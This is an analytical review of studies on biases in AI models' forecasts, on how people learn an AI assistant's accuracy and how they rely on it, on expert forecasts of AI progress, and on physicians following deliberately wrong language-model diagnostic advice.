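Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested for such a lean by asking models whether a method would achieve a particular result by a particular date. They based the questions on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, so the correct answer was yes. They also wrote versions for which the correct answer was no, changing a number, a condition or the outcome so that the source paper's abstract no longer supported the claim. After quality checks, 2,755 true claims and 3,656 altered ones remained.

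bias index = accuracy on true claims − accuracy on altered claims

The index is 1 for a model that always answers yes, because it gets every true claim right and every altered claim wrong, and −1 for a model that always answers no.

| Model | Says yes to true claims | Says yes to altered claims | Bias index | Share of all answers correct | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
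| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 90.8% | +0.84 | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% | +0.24 | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% | −0.03 | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% | −0.43 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% | −0.58 | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.6% | 22.4% | −0.60 | 51.8% | 47.6% |

The models differ greatly in how often they accept claims, but none distinguishes true claims from altered ones well enough to be useful. GPT-5.4 accepted true claims only 3 points more often than altered ones, and four models accepted altered claims slightly more often than true ones.

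If the test had not paired true claims with altered ones, these leanings would have looked like skill. On true claims alone, Llama 3.3 would have scored 93% and gpt-oss-20b 18%. On altered claims alone, Llama 3.3 would have scored 9% and gpt-oss-20b 78%.

Including both forms solves the problem only if they count equally. Altered claims make up 57% of the questions, so a model that always said no would score 57%, more than any of the six. Wu and colleagues describe their combined accuracy as corrected for response bias, but the figures in their analysis of that bias match the plain share of correct answers. That share still favours models that lean towards no, and it puts GPT-4o first and Llama 3.3 last. Averaging accuracy on the two forms gives 50% to any model that always gives the same answer. Llama 3.3 has the second-highest average and GPT-4o the second-lowest, although all six are so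 close to 50% that the ranking means little.

### Whether the lean is an error

The altered claims count as false only because one abstract does not support them, but another paper might. One true claim was that drugs favouring a particular step in opioid signalling would strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear in time. The altered version said that a method would show the same preference without strengthening pain relief, and GPT-5.4 answered yes. A different laboratory could well have reported that result. When an altered claim is true, a correct yes is counted as an error, which makes the lean towards yes look larger than it is.

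The choice of true claims creates the opposite problem for models that lean towards no. Wu and colleagues included these claims because researchers had already published the results. Most equally specific predictions about research never come true, so a forecaster who did not know how the claims were chosen would be sensible to reject nearly all of them. GPT-4o's scepticism could therefore reflect a reasonable view of science but look like a bias in this set, where 43% of the claims count as true.

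Even if these objections hold, at least one model's share of yes answers must be far from the true share of events that happened, because Llama 3.3 said yes to about 92% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b to about 20% of nearly the same ones. Questions like these can also be answered with some accuracy. In a smaller test on 100 advances in AI, people who read the same evidence as GPT-4o answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for the model. Wu and colleagues recruited these people after many of the events had happened, but told them to skip anything they recognised.

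It is also uncertain how much of GPT-5.4's lean concerns forecasting, because 4,577 of its 6,411 questions were about work published before its training data ended. The model may judge a claim true because it resembles a paper it has learned about, even if someone has altered a detail. Similarly, when GPT-5.4 was allowed to search the web without restriction, it found a paper on metal catalysts and answered yes, but overlooked a condition on particle size that the question had added. Even with such searches, it answered only 60% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

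A lean towards yes differs from optimism about scientific progress. When Wu and colleagues asked for the date of an advance, GPT-5.4's median answer for work after its training cutoff was 6.5 months too late, and GPT-4o's was 26 months too late. Part of this delay comes from how the events were selected, because every advance in the set had arrived by March 2026, so a forecast could be many years too late but only a little too early.

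### Success and failure rated separately

Whether models are optimistic is the subject of Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios with an uncertain outcome, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop considering online sales. In separate prompts, each of 16 models gave the probability of success and the probability of failure in per cent. The two should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama call their score the skew:

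skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

The researchers interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had a skew of −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a skew of −7.7. The differences between models were stable across six languages. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the skew was zero, so the skew appears only when a model has to make its own estimate.

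The interpretation does not survive a rearrangement of the formula:

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the probabilities of success and failure doesn't change the skew. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has a skew of 10, as does one with the two figures swapped. A forecaster who always expects the best and gives success 80% and failure 20% has a skew of 0. In a sample response that Cho and Koshiyama print, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. They call the resulting skew of −8 pessimistic, although the model's probability of a pass is more than three times its probability of a failure.

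A simple model of the errors shows what the skew measures. Let s be the true chance of success. Suppose optimism adds o points to success and takes o points from failure, while a lean towards yes adds y points to whichever outcome the question names. Then

P(success) = s + o + y

P(failure) = (100 − s) − o + y

skew = 2y

Optimism cancels out completely, which leaves the lean towards yes, measured in probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.4's skew of 10.0 means that its probability for the outcome it is asked about is about 5 points too high. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B were tested in both studies and leaned towards yes each time, Llama 3.3 more strongly. This agreement is consistent with the two tests measuring the same tendency, but two models are too few to establish that.

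Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) cancels y instead and leaves s + o. Cho and Koshiyama report the two estimates separately for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column of the table shows the result of averaging them this way.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
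| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Three of the five models classed as optimistic (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1) on average gave failure a higher probability than success. The balanced estimates hardly differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is classed as pessimistic, gave success a slightly higher probability than Gemini Pro 3.1 did.

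We still can't tell from these figures whether any of the models is optimistic, because that depends on s. All six are too hopeful if 40% of such plans succeed, and too gloomy if 60% do. The scenarios are invented, so they have no outcomes, and Cho and Koshiyama note that they have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They also recognise that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities rather than simply favouring success, but they still count it as optimistic.

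The evidence supports the finding that 14 models give the two opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, while two models give probabilities that add up to less. GPT-5.4, for example, gives an average of 55.5% when asked for the chance of failure. It gives 54.2% when asked for the chance of success, which implies a 45.8% chance of failure. The wording of the question therefore changes the estimated risk by almost ten percentage points, and an overseer who asks only one of the two questions will not notice.

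The same algebra applies to two other tests in the study. Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, and called six of them cautious because their skews were negative. Llama 3.3's skew was −69.6, so its two ratings added up to about 30 out of 100. A cautious adviser would have rated not acting highly, but Llama 3.3 rated both options low. The researchers also warned GPT-5.4 about optimism, saw its mean estimate fall by 3.6 points and concluded that most of the bias remained. But a warning that removed optimism would lower P(success) and raise P(failure) by the same amount, leaving the skew unchanged.

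### Base models and their chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their post-trained chat versions. Each chat version has the same architecture and pretraining as its base model.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
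| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Since the skew measures 2y, the change is in how strongly the models lean towards yes, whichever outcome the question names. Their optimism may have changed too, but Cho and Koshiyama do not report the separate estimates needed to check this for these pairs. Post-training also did not reliably make the two probabilities add up to 1, as the skew moved further from zero in six of the 11 pairs.

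Some of the comparisons are weak. The base versions of the two Llama-3.1 models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and base Mistral-Small-24B only 11% of the time. Models from one family also share much of their post-training, so five Qwen pairs are not independent tests. Still, the shifts in the Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 pairs are mostly large, and they show that post-training can move this lean in either direction, whatever pretraining contributes. Cho and Koshiyama propose, as a hypothesis to test, that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness.

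### Consistency checks

Asking for both success and failure is one example of a consistency check, a test of whether a set of forecasts obeys the rules of probability. Daniel Paleka and colleagues apply the idea to AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Such checks need no outcomes, so they can expose an error years before an event resolves. For any events A and B, coherent forecasts must satisfy rules such as these:

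P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last rule is useful for conditional forecasts, where AI systems have been weaker and the condition often never comes true. Another rule is that an event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year.

Bets can measure how serious a violation is. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to A and 60% to not A, and will bet at those odds. Someone can sell the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A happens and another that pays 1 dollar if it does not, for 60 cents each. The seller collects 1.20 dollars, pays out 1 dollar and gains 20 cents whatever happens. The violation also sets a minimum for the total error. Because the two forecasts add up to 120% and the true probabilities add up to 100%, the forecasts must be off by at least 20 percentage points in total.

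Passing one consistency check is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Cho and Koshiyama asked five models about single events and combinations of events, and the models rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts in at most 10% of cases. But when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger in steps, between 28% and 33% of the same models' estimates in English moved in the wrong direction.

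A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong in one direction. Suppose a new business has a 20% chance of making a profit, a 30% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of making a loss. A forecaster who says 50%, 30% and 20% has given valid probabilities and could extend them to any combination of events without contradiction. Nobody could guarantee a gain by betting against these forecasts, yet they overstate the chance of a profit by 30 percentage points. Overweighting recent data can also produce such errors, since a forecaster can apply an exaggerated trend consistently.

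Detecting optimism therefore requires both methods. An experimenter could choose real future events with one clearly good and one clearly bad outcome, and ask the model for the probability of each outcome in separate conversations. Averaging the good outcome's probability with one minus the bad outcome's probability would remove the lean towards yes. Once the events had resolved, an average estimate higher than the share of good outcomes would show that the model had been too optimistic.

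## People's slow learning of an AI system's accuracy

To decide when to rely on an AI system, overseers need to know how often it is right, and most have to learn this from experience. In a recent experiment, people's estimates of a system's accuracy moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. Whether this was conservatism depends on how sure people were of their initial estimates, which is hard to measure.

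### Beliefs about an assistant with fixed accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The assistant followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in one of six orders, for a total of 7,200 trials.

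On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. Given this feedback, slow learning cannot come from failing to notice the assistant's mistakes.

Biswas and colleagues' benchmark treats a belief as a record of imaginary past observations. A belief of 80% worth 10 observations is equivalent to having seen 8 correct answers out of 10. If the assistant gets 5 of the next 10 right, the belief should fall to

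(8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%

Someone who moves half as far ends at 72.5%, which looks like conservatism. But if the original belief was worth 30 observations, or 24 correct answers out of 30, Bayes' rule gives

(24 + 5) / (30 + 10) = 72.5%

The same answer can be an error for one person and correct for another. After ten trials, someone who gives their initial estimate the weight of n observations and revises it half as far as Bayes' rule requires will reach the same answer as someone who gives that estimate the weight of 2n + 10 observations and applies the rule correctly.

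### Measuring how sure people were

To find this weight, the researchers asked participants before each task how accurate they would believe the assistant to be if its next answer were correct, and how accurate if it were incorrect. For a belief of 80% worth 10 observations, the consistent answers are 82% and 73%. For one worth 30, they are 81% and 77%. The gap between the two answers is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of observations the belief is worth, so n can be calculated from it.

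Biswas and colleagues then compared each actual change in belief with the change prescribed for that participant. The slope was 0.52 when they kept only hypothetical answers that passed strict quality checks, and 0.47 with looser checks. These slopes are based on changes in percentage points, so they cannot be compared directly with update slopes in log-odds.

The strict checks left 3,430 updates, fewer than half of the trials. To include more participants, the researchers assigned a weight of 5, 10 or 20 observations to those whose hypothetical answers were unusable, and the slope stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. But participants with usable answers kept the weights inferred from those answers, so this analysis does not test whether those weights were right.

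Random errors in the weights could lower the slope, just as noise from wording could in Imran and colleagues' tests of language models. But such errors should also push many individual slopes above 1. Suppose two perfect Bayesians each have beliefs worth 10 observations, but their answers to hypothetical questions imply weights of 2 and 18. After the first outcome, their slopes would be 0.27 and 1.73. Biswas and colleagues found that most participants' slopes were below 1.

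A consistent error in the hypothetical answers is harder to rule out. Asking about a correct and an incorrect answer side by side may encourage people to give clearly different numbers. If a perfect Bayesian whose belief is worth 30 observations answers 85% and 75% instead of 81% and 77%, their belief will seem to be worth only 9 observations. Over ten trials, they would then appear to move slightly less than half as far as they should.

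The finding therefore holds only in a weaker form. Participants moved about half as far as their own hypothetical answers implied, so either their updates were too small or those answers exaggerated how much they would learn. The size of the first few updates could help show which explanation is right. On the first trial, a conservative participant with a weight of 10 would close 1/22 of the distance to the outcome, and a Bayesian with a weight of 30 would close 1/31. By the tenth trial, both would close 1/40.

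The grammar task raises another doubt about the benchmark. An accuracy of 30% on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance, so people could reasonably have assumed that no real product is that bad and attributed the early mistakes to bad luck. But separate regressions for the three tasks showed a similar pattern, so this cannot be the only reason people updated slowly.

### Trust carried over between tasks

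Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler regression. Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but this is too strict. The same assistant performed all three tasks, and competence at one is some evidence of competence at another.

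Stable differences between people could also produce this correlation. Starting beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. More trusting people would tend to give high numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell from 3.0 points to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

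That estimate is probably too low, because each participant switched tasks only twice. A participant who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high too. If they then start the third task at their normal level, the comparison shows a higher final belief followed by a lower starting belief, which hides some of the carry-over.

The order of the tasks is better evidence because the experimenters controlled it. Participants' starting belief was 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, so using the assistant where it was 90% accurate rather than 30% raised their next starting belief by about 5 points. Some trust carried over, but probably less than the original correlation suggests.

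### How beliefs affected reliance

The more accurate participants believed the assistant to be, the more often they let it answer. In Biswas and colleagues' regression, a rise in believed accuracy from 20% to 80% tripled the odds of relying on the assistant, for example from a 40% chance to a 67% chance. Participants who were more confident in their own ability relied on it less. When the regression included both factors, a 10-point rise in each almost cancelled out.

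Someone who only wanted correct answers would switch to the assistant as soon as its chance of being right exceeded their own. Participants' choices changed much more gradually. In the worked example, the conservative belief is 7.5 points too high, which would raise the odds of relying on the assistant by only about 15%.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs mainly drove these choices, but the task also had a large effect. At the same stated belief, the odds of relying on the assistant were more than three times as high for pictures as for grammar, which is about the effect of a 65-point difference in belief. The tasks differed in difficulty and in how confident people felt, and this regression did not include confidence.

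### Physicians and a false classification

Feedback about single answers makes an AI system's mistakes obvious, but in medicine a mistake may show up only as a pattern across many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied this situation in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

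The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

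| | Drug works | Drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians treated patients labelled as sensitive to the drug differently from those labelled as having low sensitivity, and thought the drug worked better for the sensitive group. As a result, when the drug worked, the low-sensitivity group had about five fewer recoveries out of 30 than the other group. At the end of the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The second experiment did not include this question, so the rating comes from 105 of the 223 physicians.

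Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. The first experiment supports this only weakly, because nobody asked the physicians what they expected before they saw any patients. If they had expected ratings of 90 and 20, for instance, ending at 69.5 and 51.0 would mean they had learned a lot.

The evidence against the labels was also limited. An average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With samples of that size, the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a physician who initially trusted the labels could reasonably have continued to trust them somewhat. The physicians' own decisions also made the labels look more accurate. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered overall,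 compared with 48% of the other.

That last explanation fails when the drug has no effect, because treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, yet the ratings still differed by 20 points. The evidence that the drug was useless was also fairly strong. An average physician in the "low sensitivity" group would have seen about 8 of 11 treated patients and about 13 of 19 untreated patients recover, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of 47.

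Vinas and colleagues suggest several causes, including automation bias and a tendency to see an effect when treatment and recovery are both common. Neither experiment had a comparison group that received labels from a human expert, so the results do not show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, internet volunteers made similar errors with a classification system that the instructions did not explicitly call AI. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable also did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

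### When trust falls quickly

Research on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people, seems to point the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,300 participants in total. In the first, participants forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some saw feedback on 15 of a statistical model's forecasts, some on 15 of their own, some on both, and some on neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

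Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues say this is because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes can be reasonable. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research that found people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms. Suppose someone expects 95% accuracy, gives that expectation the weight of 10 observations, and then sees 5 correct answers out of 10. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 72.5%. Someone who updated conservatively, moving only half as far, would still lower theirs by about 11 points. The error in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies was participants' subsequent choice to turn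 down a forecaster they had seen perform better.

Conservatism and algorithm aversion can occur together, because a small drop in confidence is enough to reverse a choice if the person thought the algorithm only slightly better than the alternative. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs on a scale, which shows how small each change is, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked for a single choice covering all ten forecasts.

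The experiments suggest several conditions that affect how fast trust falls:

- High expectations make a large fall more likely. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) names inflated expectations as one possible cause of algorithm aversion, along with doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes.
- A mistake is easy to see when a forecast misses a known number. No single patient could prove Vinas and colleagues' labels wrong, because some sensitive patients fail to recover and some insensitive ones recover.
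- People can abandon an algorithm more easily if they have another forecaster to turn to. The physicians had no competing classification.

Biswas and colleagues' participants saw every mistake the assistant made and still updated slowly, so visible mistakes alone do not make trust fall sharply. None of these experiments varied the three conditions separately, so the relative importance of the conditions is unknown. Biswas and colleagues' data could test algorithm aversion more directly, because algorithm aversion predicts a larger slope after the assistant's mistakes than after its correct answers.

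Expertise has no consistent effect either. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also cites evidence that aversion is often stronger among experts, but Vinas and colleagues' physicians followed the AI's labels. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people learn from AI recommendations, describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them. Part of the difference may be that the radiologists could read the scans themselves, whereas the physicians knew nothing about their patients except the label.

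### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

AI experts have also often underestimated how capable AI systems would become. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

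A reader commented below the post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A difference of a few problems is weak evidence about the general pace of progress, although the forecast for 2026 was still too low.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks. They gave 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Experts on AI gave higher probabilities, but these still averaged only 24.6%. The four outcomes were not independent, since one unexpected improvement in language models could have caused them all.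 Based on the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four happening could therefore be as high as 2.3%, compared with about 3 in 100,000 if they had been independent.

A forecast can be too low simply because the forecaster started from a wrong assumption, so underestimating progress does not by itself establish conservatism. The 2022 forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

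Repeated forecasts by the same people are more informative. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in spring 2026 to repeat a forecast from nine months earlier. They rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of the forecasters raised their answer by more than one point, while 11% lowered theirs by that much, in effect predicting that a given level of impact would come later.

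These revisions are small, but nobody knows how large they should have been. Better benchmark scores may be weak evidence about society in 2040, and forecasters who already expected rapid progress had less reason to change their answers. The strength of the starting belief matters here, as it does for trust in an assistant. The institute could ask forecasters in advance how they would revise their answer if a benchmark reached a certain score, then compare this with how they revise it when that happens. As with Biswas and colleagues' hypothetical questions, people might overstate how much they would revise.

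Answers to another survey question suggest that experts underestimated the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies rapid growth, with a doubling about every seven months. But on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase forecast for the year had already happened.

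Forecasters who expected a different pace of progress have made different errors. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group whose median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Conservatism may have contributed to the other experts' errors, but the evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that they expected slower progress from the start.

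## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

People who see an AI system's results many times can slowly learn how often it is right. A physician with one patient and one recommendation has no such record and must judge the recommendation against the patient's symptoms and test results. Accepting a recommendation that this evidence clearly contradicts is automation bias.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. Errors of commission are easy to study because an experimenter can insert a mistake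 into the advice and see who follows it.

### Errors inserted into GPT-4o's recommendations

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

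Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. The plan registered before the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), awards points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
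| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points, and statistical adjustment raised it to 14.0. The interval around the adjusted gap may be too narrow, because it is about as wide as it would be if all 264 answers were independent, and six answers from one physician tend to resemble each other. But even an interval twice as wide would exclude zero.

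These averages understate the harm on the altered cases, because half of the advice was still correct. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If only their scores fell, the drop on the altered cases was about 40 points. Both estimates are too high if physicians who spotted an error also began to distrust the correct advice.

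### Whether the source of the advice matters

The trial shows that wrong advice made physicians' answers worse. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial does not isolate automation bias. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, equates the bias with the gap in scores between the two groups, but a misprint in a textbook could also produce such a gap.

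Adding two groups would address the objection. One would receive the same wrong advice under a colleague's name, and the other would receive the correct advice under that name. Suppose wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 28 points when it appears to come from an AI and by 25 points when it appears to come from a colleague. Then only 3 of the 28 points would be due to the advice appearing to come from an AI.

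A group without any advice would show whether physicians could have solved the cases alone. According to the registry entry, trained doctors should be able to identify the errors. The high scores in the group with the original advice do not confirm this, because those physicians had been given good answers. If physicians working alone would have scored 70%, the gap would come mostly from the benefit of correct advice and less from the harm of wrong advice. Including such a group is practical, since an earlier Pakistani trial had 58 physicians work on six cases either with or without a language model (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

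*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already compared advice labelled as coming from an AI system with advice labelled as coming from a human, though humans wrote all of it. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis from an adviser. Some participants were told that the adviser was an AI system, and others that it was an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones.

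Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference to the diagnoses in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had that label, so physicians' opinion of a system may not predict how much it influences them. In both cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis each time.

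This supports the objection, since wrong advice did much of its harm even when physicians thought a person had given it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis anchors people, who then look for features that fit it, which would happen with any adviser. But their experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of how the advice was labelled. Among physicians who were not radiologists, accurate advice raised the log-odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.91 under one label, and the figures are compatible with an increase of between 0.79 and 2.01 under the other.

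A language model also explains its reasons in fluent prose, which might persuade physicians more than a short note does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that read medical images, found that the source of a false finding mattered, but acknowledges that it manipulated the source less cleanly than Gaube and colleagues did. Agents may also react differently from physicians.

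Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the same review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

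Experiments like these supply far more wrong advice than a useful product would, so they can't show how often physicians are misled in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a trial with real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's output wholesale. The trial reveals little about how physicians respond to serious errors, because the researchers did not plant any.

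### A warning next to the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in June 2026, describes a follow-up trial that tested whether a warning could help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

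The light depended on three language models' average confidence that the recommendation was right. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that level but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it does not separate the warnings' effect when the advice was wrong from their effect when it was correct, and their usefulness depends on both. The same average could come from a gain of 15.2 points on the cases with wrong advice and no change on the others. It could also come from a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 4.8 points on correct advice, if the warnings led physicians to reject good recommendations. In a hospital whose system is right in 90% of cases,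 the warnings would raise the average score by 1.5 points in the first scenario and lower it by 2.3 in the second.

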